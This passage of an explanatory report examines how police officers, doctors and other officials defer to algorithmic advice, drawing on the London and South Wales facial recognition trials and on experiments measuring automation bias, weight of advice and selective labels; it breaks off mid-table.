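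Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in the London trials at Soho and Romford, where officers completed 17 identity checks. All nine people they wrongly stopped had scored 0.60 or less, and six of the eight they rightly stopped had scored 0.61 or more. With a threshold of 0.59 instead of 0.55, the force would have avoided seven of the nine mistaken stops but missed two of the eight correct ones. Seventeen checks is a small sample, though, and it's easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the results. The 0.55 threshold also didn't bind everyone. In Romford, officers on the street carried phones that listed possible matches in order of score, including some below the threshold.

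### In the control room

When the Stratford alert appeared, the officers had to decide on the balance of probabilities whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Two people usually made this decision together, comparing eyes, noses, jawlines and hairlines. Some also considered the offence on file, which in the Stratford case was for firearms. The offence can make an alert harder to dismiss, even though it can't show whether the faces match.

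Trainers in South Wales had told officers to ignore the similarity score and look at the pictures. Officers commonly read the scores aloud anyway and remarked on high ones, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. The London log is consistent with this. In Soho and Romford, officers acted on six of the seven alerts that scored at least 0.61 and on 15 of the 30 that scored less. But the log can't show that the scores influenced them, because faces that the software scores as similar will often look similar to an officer too.

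The officers had also heard mixed messages before they started. Every London briefing included the instruction that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity. But at one briefing an officer said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into" it, and at another an officer called the technology very accurate. The people who operated it had more nuanced views.

Boredom took different forms in the two trials. In Cardiff, officers grew frustrated with a stream of obviously wrong alerts. In London, they watched an uneventful screen for hours until an alert suddenly gave them something to do. Fussey and colleagues suggest that tedium might make officers more likely to side with the computer, because acting on an alert brings relief. The Stratford case is consistent with this idea, but one alert isn't enough to test it. Fussey and Murray propose measuring whether officers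 accept more alerts, and make more mistakes, after long quiet periods.

Some officers became more sceptical. In London, they acted on each of the first seven alerts that anyone could respond to. Midway through the third observed deployment, they rejected one for the first time, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on the street. From that alert onwards, they dismissed 16 of 35. But the change wasn't steady. They dismissed six of nine alerts on the second day in Soho, then only two of eight at the first Romford deployment.

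One officer in South Wales lost trust in the alerts after his van produced no correct ones, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests on the same day. Although the software was the same everywhere, his scepticism may have been reasonable for the street he was watching, or it could equally have been a reaction to bad luck.

### From the radio to the street

The street team in Stratford stood only a few metres from the cameras, which made it easier to catch people but left the control room very little time. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second reaches a team 7 metres away in 5 seconds and a team 42 metres away in 30. The longer distance gives officers time to compare the faces properly, but the person may disappear before reaching the team. Fussey and Murray argue that forces should accept that risk and give officers more time, because most of the matches they checked were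 wrong.

An officer who accepts an alert still has to describe the person over the radio, and when the description is vague, the officers on the street must decide for themselves whom to approach. In Soho, one image showed only the face of a blond man in his twenties, and the street team had to look for him among the Christmas crowds in Leicester Square. In Romford, officers searched for someone in a black coat with a fur hood on the coldest day of the winter. In Cardiff, one man disappeared faster than expected because he was riding a bicycle that had been cropped out of the camera image.

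Officers also decide how to approach a person. They usually asked for an identity document, and if the person had none, they could use a mobile fingerprint scanner. In February 2019, street officers in Romford reacted to an alert on their phones before the control room had rejected it. Five plainclothes officers surrounded the wrong person, a 14-year-old in school uniform, and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed.

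A mistaken stop can have consequences that an error count doesn't show. In Soho, an identity check proved that the system had matched the wrong man, but officers found he was wanted for something else and arrested him. In a statement reproduced by Statewatch (2018), South Wales Police said it had arrested nobody after a false alert led to an intervention. The statement doesn't include the number of people it had stopped.

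Some encounters began without an alert. One Romford officer photographed a person who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, and an arrest followed. Computer Weekly reports that its journalist saw officers stop two people who had covered their faces near the van. Alert counts don't include these people, although the officers would have had no reason to approach them if the cameras had not been there.

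### What happened to 42 alerts

The system produced 46 alerts during the six London deployments. Fussey and Murray exclude one repeat and three alerts that came before the street teams were in place, which leaves 42.

| Deployment | Alerts | Dismissed | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
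| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 26 alerts (62%) credible enough to act on. They completed 22 stops, and 14 of the people they stopped were not the ones on the watchlist.

The table in Fussey and colleagues' 2021 article, published two years later, adds up to 43 alerts, of which 27 were judged credible and 9 proved correct. The extra alert was for the 15-year-old in Romford, who walked past the cameras again 78 minutes after his first alert. The Metropolitan Police's evaluators kept the second alert in their statistics, but officers had already dealt with him and did not stop him again. The figures of 42, 26 and 8 are therefore better for studying decisions, and the article's text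 also uses 42 and 26.

At the Champions League final, by contrast, officers in South Wales judged only 78 of 2,632 alerts credible, or 3%. They had an older algorithm, poor photographs and enormous crowds, and rejecting a plainly wrong alert takes little independence, so the low rate doesn't show that they were 20 times as independent as their London colleagues. The 2,632 alerts also include 367 from a test list of police staff. Because the logbooks are incomplete, Davies and colleagues could not establish what officers had decided about 654 of the 2,710 alerts at the three events that used the older algorithm.

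The Six Nations matches offer a fairer comparison, because by then South Wales Police had installed the newer algorithm that London also used. South Wales officers judged 22 of 48 alerts credible, or 46%. London's lower threshold should have let through more poor matches, yet its officers acted on a larger share of alerts. London officers may have been readier to intervene, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since London officers sometimes acted on alerts they disagreed about.

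### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray saw a *presumption to intervene*, meaning that officers leaned towards stopping a person once an alert had sounded. What happened when officers were unsure is more informative than the follow rate, which can't establish this presumption alone.

When officers in a London control room disagreed about an alert, they always settled the disagreement by trying to stop the person, and they made this a policy during the last deployment. Officers in South Wales sometimes settled disagreements differently, so the software doesn't make this choice unavoidable.

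Sometimes the control room radioed a description while its officers were still comparing the faces. This gave them time to think and let the street team start looking. An attempted stop followed every time, including when the control room eventually decided that the match wasn't credible. Apparently, the street team could take "look for this woman" to mean "stop this woman".

In Romford, street officers with phones frequently overruled control room decisions not to stop someone. Force planners had meant the phones to give officers a second chance to reject a poor match, but the officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone. At the last deployment, they made the decisive choice at least five times, and stopped two people who were correctly matched and three who were not.

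Part of this lean could come from the procedure, even if no officer trusts the computer too much. Suppose the control room approves half of all alerts and street officers, judging separately, also approve half. Then 25% of alerts lead to a stop if both must approve, and 75% do if either approval is enough. Real officers would agree more often than chance, which would bring both figures closer to 50%, but requiring only one approval would still lead to more stops. Officers can also reverse a decision to let someone go while the person is still in view, but they can't undo a stop.

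Officers' tendency to act also had benefits. On the second day in Soho, one officer left the van to intercept someone while colleagues were concluding from an age difference that the match was wrong. It was the only correct match that day. In Romford, street officers arrested a wanted person whose alert the control room had dismissed. After the arrest for malicious communications in Soho, the arresting officer looked at the two pictures and instantly but wrongly judged that they showed different people. In three of the eight correct stops, an officer comparing faces rejected the match or was about to. Waiting for the control room would have protected the schoolboy, but it would also have let at least one wanted person go.

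Computer Weekly treats the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. The chase across Leicester Square may be an example, but the overall pattern could have other causes. An officer who thinks a match has a one-in-three chance of being right may still want to check, because an identity check takes the officer a few minutes and the suspect may be dangerous. That officer may be giving too little weight to how the stop affects an innocent person, but isn't relying too heavily on the computer's output. A rule about how sure an officer must be before stopping someone might change such a decision, but more training in comparing faces wouldn't.

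### Why the researchers call it "assisted"

Police and suppliers often call facial recognition *automated*. Both research teams prefer *assisted*, because the software suggests a match and officers decide what to do about it. An automated passport gate, by comparison, can confirm a traveller's identity itself. The term *assisted* draws attention to the choice of camera site, watchlist and threshold, and makes it harder for a force to blame a mistaken stop on an algorithm.

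The word "assisted" could also make the officers sound more in control than they were. In Stratford they acted on all five alerts, so a machine that ordered a stop after every alert would have produced the same result. Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens warned a House of Lords committee in 2021, in evidence quoted by Computer Weekly, that a human decision can become an automated one in practice if officers rely too much on a system's output. "Assisted" is a good description of how a force divides the work, but an assessor still has to find out whether officers ever disagree with the system and what happens when they do.

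### How much the London alerts can show

Eight correct stops out of 22 is 36%. If the 22 were a random sample of such stops, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 57%. The stops came from six deployments with different sites, cameras and watchlists, so that range is probably too narrow.

Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed or the four who disappeared. The system may have been right about as few as 8 of the 42 people or, in principle, as many as 28. Some dismissals were surely sound, since according to the log two matches were of the wrong gender and another was of a different ethnicity. But officers also doubted three matches that were correct, which is a reason to suspect that they dismissed some wanted people.

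Leaving aside the four people lost in the crowd, officers acted on at least 47% of the wrong alerts. They made 14 mistaken stops and dismissed 16 alerts, so there were 30 wrong alerts if every dismissal was justified, and fewer if not. This share is a better test of the officers' judgement than the ratio Fussey and Murray use. They describe human judgement of the alerts as "extremely unreliable" because only eight of the 26 that officers accepted proved correct, but that ratio depends partly on how many alerts were wrong to begin with, which was not the officers' doing.

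The officers knew that researchers were watching, and politicians and regulators also visited the control room. This could have made the officers more careful than usual, or keener to show the technology at work. In London, those involved generally thought that the system would improve policing and that the difficulty was proving this to outsiders. The observations don't show which influence was stronger.

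The most serious gap is that neither study shows what the same officers would have done without the system, or with a tip from another source. If a colleague had radioed that a woman wanted for firearms offences had just walked into Westfield, the team might have rushed after her in the same way. The studies establish where officers made choices and how they tended to choose in uncertain cases, but they can't measure how much of that tendency the computer caused.

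### How to count a mistake

People quote very different error rates for these trials, mostly because they use different denominators. The table shows error rates calculated in three ways from the same 42 London alerts.

| What is counted | London figure | How it treats doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong people among completed identity checks | 14 of 22 (64%) | Leaves out dismissed alerts and people lost in the crowd |
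| Alerts that officers dismissed | 16 of 42 (38%) | Takes officers' judgement as correct, so a mistaken stop counts as a success |
| Alerts that no identity check confirmed | 34 of 42 (81%) | Counts every unchecked alert as wrong |

Fussey and Murray used the first method for their conclusions. Davies and colleagues used the second in Wales, where a "true positive" meant a match that the officers believed. Their figures measure how often officers agreed with the software, so they can't show whether the officers were right. The campaign group Big Brother Watch seems to have used the third for its widely cited claim that 98% of police matches nationally were false. Most of the alerts behind that figure probably came from the Champions League final.

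Defenders of the technology divide the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned, as in the Home Office's figure of 1 in 6,000. If 100,000 people had walked past the London cameras, the 14 mistaken stops would have affected 0.014% of them. Both figures measure the risk to a passer-by, not the reliability of an alert.

### Research since the trials

Fussey and Murray (2025) return to the subject in their book *Facial recognition surveillance*. The book draws on ethnographic access to police deployments, according to CGHR, a Cambridge human rights research centre that hosted a talk by both authors. They examine how the technology changes police practice, criticize the scientific and legal arguments for expanding its use, and introduce the idea of "compound human rights harm".

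Computer Weekly describes a growing body of research on how live facial recognition affects officers' suspicions. Much of the work it cites from after the trials is legal analysis, including a 2025 paper in which Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone doesn't give an officer reasonable suspicion. The article relies on the 2019 report and the 2021 study for evidence of what officers do when an alert appears. Its argument that officers lean towards intervening is still based largely on 42 alerts from before March 2019, although British police now scan millions of faces a year.

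## Measure how far people follow a system

The officers in Stratford acted on all five alerts, but that doesn't show whether they deferred to the software or thought the faces looked alike. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors accept 90% of a tool's diagnoses, that doesn't show how much they defer to it, because doctors and a good tool will often reach the same diagnosis independently.

### Agreement without deference

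Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly without looking at a tool that answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will still agree on 74% of the questions, since both are right on 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1). If the tool errs only on questions that the doctor also gets wrong, they will agree on 90%, even though the tool still has no influence on the doctor.

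Real doctors show the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw the answers of CORA, a language-model system that searches medical literature and cites what it finds, and could change their own. The published counts imply that at least 473 of the 736 answers (64%) matched CORA's before the doctors had seen it. Afterwards, between 78% and 87% matched; this is a range because the counts don't show which wrong answers were identical. An assessor who had only the later figure would attribute to CORA a lot of agreement that existed before the doctors saw its answers.

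The most informative cases are those in which the doctor and CORA disagreed at first and one of them was right. In 171 cases CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, and the doctor switched to the correct answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of them (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues call these shares *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. A doctor who always switched would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never switched would score the reverse.

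### Experiments that isolate the effect of advice

Asking people for an answer before and after the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did, shows each person's own judgement of each case. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, with nearly 800 participants. Both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. An officer in a police van always sees the alert first, so a before-and-after experiment may understate how much the officer defers.

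Researchers can avoid the problem by giving advice in some randomly chosen cases and withholding it in others, as in the Dane County bail trial. Any average difference between the two groups' decisions must then come from the advice or from chance. But opposite changes can cancel out. If a tool turns five releases into detentions and five detentions into releases, it has changed ten decisions without changing the detention rate.

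In a third design, researchers plant wrong advice in the system's output. When people accept it, the reason can't be that they and the system both reached the right answer. They may still have made the same mistake on their own, so the experiment needs a group without advice. If 20% of unaided doctors choose a particular wrong diagnosis, and 50% choose it when a tool recommends it, the advice accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. Planting errors in the files of real patients or defendants would be unethical, so researchers use old images and invented cases.

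Researchers can also show different people different scores for the same case, or choose at random which of two scores each person sees. If the decisions differ, the case can't be the reason. This method works even when nobody can say which decision was correct, as in university admissions.

### Weight of advice

When people give a numerical estimate, researchers can measure how far they move. *Weight of advice* is the distance a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

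weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A probation officer thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. After seeing an automated tool's estimate of 60%, the officer settles on 30%. The officer has moved a quarter of the way toward the tool's estimate, so the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. An officer who ignored the tool would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1. At 0.5 the officer weighs both estimates equally, so only a higher score amounts to deference.

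Whether a weight of 0.25 is too little depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the officer. Suppose the officer's estimates are typically off by *s* points and the tool's by *a* points, neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The weight on the tool that makes the final estimate most accurate on average is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²). With typical errors of 20 points for the officer and 10 for the tool, the best weight is 400 / 500, or 0.8. An officer who averages the two estimates gives the tool a weight of 0.5 and so relies on it too little. If the two are equally accurate, 0.5 is the best weight.

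The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes the score a lot. An officer who goes from 58% to 62% after advice of 60% scores 2. An average of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromises, or from one in which half ignore the tool and half copy it. The score also doesn't show whether a decision changed. If a court detains people rated above 50%, moving from 20% to 30% makes no difference to the defendant, but moving from 45% to 55% does.

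### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

The classic evidence for automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately make an automated aid err. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight simulation in which participants overlooked events that the aid failed to flag. They also did the wrong thing roughly two-thirds of the time when the aid told them to. Because gauges that they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid, this is hard to explain as reasonable trust in a good adviser.

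Dietvorst and colleagues instead measured whether people would hand the decision over to a model. A person who refuses may still move their own forecast a long way towards the model's when allowed to adjust it.

Logg, Minson and Moore used weight of advice in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those who believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among the others. Logg and colleagues called this preference *algorithm appreciation*. Even at 0.45, participants on average gave their own guess slightly more weight than the advice.

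Aversion and appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants became averse after watching the model make mistakes, while Logg's had seen no record of the algorithm's errors. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to the choice Dietvorst offered. Experienced forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

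### Matching faces after a computer's verdict

An officer who opens an alert already knows that the software has found a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this kind of knowledge affects people's comparison of two faces. In their study, 376 paid volunteers in Maryland rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or a human had made that decision earlier. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person", and the other half saw it labelled "different people".

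The labels shifted ratings by a full step, the distance between "not sure" and "somewhat certain". Volunteers reported trusting humans less than computers at this task, but decisions attributed to a human shifted their ratings just as much as those attributed to a computer.

Earlier researchers had suggested that labels distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with *signal detection theory*, which separates two parts of a judgement. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells matching pairs from non-matching ones. The *criterion* is how much resemblance the person demands before calling two faces the same. The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion but did not change their sensitivity, so the volunteers were still looking at the faces properly.

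Suppose a person accepts 77% of true matches and 23% of false ones. In the standard version of the theory, lowering the criterion by half a standard deviation raises those figures to 89% and 40%, although the person is no worse at telling faces apart. An officer could therefore study an alert carefully and still accept too many false matches. Some shift is reasonable if the software is accurate, but the shift was not reasonable in this experiment, because every pair carried both labels and the labels were right only half the time.

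Officers on the street may also have only seconds to decide. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Overall, its verdicts improved accuracy at every time limit, most of all at two seconds. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at every time limit.

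A larger improvement under time pressure doesn't by itself show that people defer more. Suppose people accept half of the system's corrections. If they start with 20% of answers wrong, correct verdicts can fix about 10% of all answers. If haste raises their errors to 35%, the same willingness to switch fixes about 17%. To show that haste makes people more deferential, researchers have to compare how often people switch at each speed when they disagree with the system. There was also little data on wrong verdicts, because each person saw only two at each speed. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

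Difficulty seems to matter independently of time. Barragan, Howard and colleagues compared faces with and without surgical masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022). The algorithm's decisions swayed people more when the faces were masked. People who can see less of a face have good reason to rely on the software, unless the mask has also made the software less accurate.

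### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

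| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, the harm is still about 30 points. A hospital shouldn't expect losses this large from a product that errs less often, but the experiment is strong evidence that experience reduces the effect without removing it.

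Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether professional radiologists assessing chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though they and the AI had often relied on the same features of the image.

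A radiologist can give an AI's finding too much or too little weight if she misjudges whether its evidence is independent of hers. For example, she might think a disease is as likely as not, then see a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also reports odds of 4 to 1. If it used separate evidence, she should multiply the odds and reach 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it detected only the same shadow, its report adds no evidence, and she should stay at 80%.

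The two experiments are compatible because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight across all cases and still give it too much when it is wrong. Any weight on a wrong prediction moves the estimate away from the truth. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists responded to planted errors, while Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal user of all the available information. A hospital that looked only at the planted errors might tell its radiologists to trust the AI less, even though most already trusted it too little.

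*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

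That average probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss in those cases was 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points. But the trial had no group without recommendations, so some of this loss is help the doctors missed rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

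In the skin diagnosis experiment, Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice with a persuasive explanation did not lower physicians' accuracy. Lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw only a wrong AI answer and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it, according to the digital health site DHInsights. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 111 medical students, misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it.

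Citations may have a similar effect on doctors. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported CORA. Some may have been persuaded by CORA's answer first and then judged the citations generously, although they were asked to keep the two judgements separate.

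### Advice that suits what officials already believe

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both automation bias and *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's beliefs. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more often than those who believed it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this result as showing no evidence of automation bias.

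That interpretation depends on comparing an algorithm with a person. Howard's volunteers also responded equally to computers and humans, and the labels moved them a full step either way. A welfare office that wants to know whether officials trust computers more than colleagues can compare how they respond to advice from an algorithm and from an expert. If it wants to know whether a new score will change decisions, it needs to compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without any advice.

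The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. The third experiment used the same approach with 1,345 civil servants, who showed no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but a single experiment after the scandal can't test it, and civil servants may differ from the general public for other reasons.

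Police officers also seem to prefer advice that confirms their own view. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust.

Agreement and deference are especially easy to confuse here. Suppose that, without advice, 70% of officers would patrol area A and 30% would patrol area B. Whichever area the system recommends, half of the officers who would have chosen the other one switch. Then 85% follow a recommendation to patrol A, but 65% follow a recommendation to patrol B. The officers are equally open to both recommendations, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from what they would have done anyway. To find selective adherence, an assessor has to check whether people who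 would have decided otherwise are more likely to switch when the advice fits a stereotype.

### The same applicant with a different score

Most of these experiments used volunteers or invented cases. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real decisions on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's prediction of whether the university would admit the applicant. The university used the scores to direct officers' attention, not to admit or reject anyone automatically.

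The researchers trained one model on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who didn't know which model had produced it. This let the researchers vary an applicant's score without inventing a bad one or using a model they knew was worse.

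Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in. This doesn't show how closely officers followed the scores, because strong applicants get high scores and also impress people who read their essays. Lee and colleagues measured *algorithmic sensitivity*, the difference in the chance of admission when officers see the higher of an applicant's two scores rather than the lower. If officers admitted 40% of applicants with the higher score on display and 30% with the lower one, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

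Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the difference in admission rate was 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily explain it. Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects. When the scores were three steps apart, showing the higher one raised the admission rate if it came from one model and lowered the rate if it came from the other.

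The result rules out a large absolute effect but not a sizable relative one. Officers admitted about 4% of these applicants, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. An applicant who missed that increase because of the choice of training data would have a fair complaint.

Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers paid little attention to the scores or took them seriously but discounted small differences. Every officer saw some score, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without one. A score could have led officers to read certain applications earlier or more carefully, for example, even if a one-point change made little difference.

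### Why the findings conflict

Expertise is one of the clearer influences, but whether it improves accuracy depends on the quality of the advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, while Logg's experienced forecasters lost accuracy by resisting good advice. Both groups gave their own judgement more weight, so an experiment that tests only one kind of advice will make experts look better or worse than they are. A job title is also a poor measure of expertise. Hua and colleagues note that professionals with experience of matching faces can perform much like people who have never done it.

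Feedback could explain some of the remaining differences in how far people follow a system. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, while Dietvorst's participants saw a model make mistakes before they chose whether to use it. These experiences would make people more likely to follow the first system than the second, even if both were equally reliable. Working officials may get very selective feedback. A street officer finds out within minutes when an alert leads to the wrong person, but usually doesn't find out when the control room has dismissed a correct alert.

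The task affects how easily people can check the advice. Skitka's participants could check it against a gauge, while somebody who has seen two faces for two seconds can compare the computer's answer only with a fading impression. Prior belief matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as with a prediction about a teacher's future performance.

The effect of stakes is much less certain, because these experiments did little to vary them. A doctor who could harm a patient might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it because going against a computer's recommendation would be harder to defend. The admissions officers made important decisions and the score barely swayed them, but they were also experienced, had whole applications to read, and were free to ignore the score. The experiment doesn't show which of these conditions kept them from relying on it more.

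### How far laboratory results carry over

Laboratory experiments are better at showing what can sway people than at predicting how many decisions a system will change at work. A major reason is that researchers plant errors far more often than a good system makes them. With CORA, whose errors were real, doctors gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. Those 48 cases made up only 6.5% of the total, so the harm affected 2.3% of all decisions. If CORA had been wrong in half of the cases, the same tendency would have harmed many more decisions.

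It would still be risky to multiply a laboratory rate by a hospital's or police force's own error rate, because people may become worse at noticing errors as errors become rarer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes research in which people missed 25% of non-matching faces when half of the pairs didn't match, but nearly 50% when only a tenth didn't. Most experiments on people who work with face-matching algorithms use equal numbers of matches and mismatches. That may make passport officers look better than they are, since very few travellers carry somebody else's passport. The problem may apply less to police officers who check watchlist alerts, because many or most of their alerts can be wrong.

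Working conditions in experiments also differ from those in real work. A volunteer who compares faces online has no supervisor, no queue and no colleague waiting on the pavement. A caseworker may use the same tool thousands of times and learn where it fails, or may stop checking it. Few experiments last long enough to show which happens. Small samples, such as the 27 radiologists and the 44 doctors in Pakistan, add to the uncertainty.

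The available field experiments have found smaller effects on average. Besides the admissions result, Lee and colleagues cite the Dane County trial, where a risk assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But the officials in both experiments had time and other information, and neither experiment tested alerts that require action within seconds. The laboratory studies of faces give good reason to expect more deference in a police van than in an admissions office, but they can't show how much more.

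A police force could adapt the admissions experiment to test whether high similarity scores make officers more likely to attempt a stop, which the London log couldn't show. If two equally accurate algorithms scored the same pair at 0.58 and 0.64, the force could randomly choose which score the officer saw. Over enough alerts, a higher rate of attempted stops after the higher scores would show that the scores themselves had influenced officers.

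## Judge whether departures from the system improve decisions

An experiment that varies the scores officers see can show whether the scores influence their decisions, but not whether following the scores would improve those decisions. To judge that, an assessor has to compare what happened after each override with what would have happened if the operator had followed the recommendation. Courts can rarely make this comparison from their own records, because they learn whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases the defendant.

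### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 of a judge's defendants and detaining the rest. The judge detains 100 of the people the tool recommended releasing and releases 100 of the people it recommended detaining, so the number of releases stays at 1,000. Of the 100 people released against the recommendation, 30 miss court.

Whether the swap was a good one depends on how many of the other 100 people, who are in jail, would have missed court if released. If 15 would have, the overrides added 15 failures, and if 45 would have, they prevented 15, but the court's records would be the same in both cases.

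Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because outcomes exist only for some decisions and the operator's own choices determine which. If the judge followed the tool's recommendation to release 900 people and 90 of them missed court, an assessor can't safely assume the same 10% rate for the 100 people in jail, because the judge picked them out for some reason. If one of them had told the police that he was about to leave the state, 10% is probably too low for him.

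The gap also gives judges one-sided feedback, like the feedback police officers get when they dismiss alerts. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a lender or judge can see a mistake only after granting the loan or releasing the defendant. An assessor who counts only known failures will repeat the bias, since a judge who detained everyone would have no known failures.

### What other judges' decisions reveal

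Many courts assign cases by rota, so which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and outcomes missing from one judge's cases can be estimated from another's.

Suppose a more lenient colleague also has 1,000 defendants whom the tool recommends releasing. The colleague releases all of them, and 105 miss court. The first judge's 1,000 should also include about 105 people who would miss court if released. Of the 900 whom that judge released, 90 missed court, so about 15 of the 100 in jail must be people who would have missed it too.

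| | People released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
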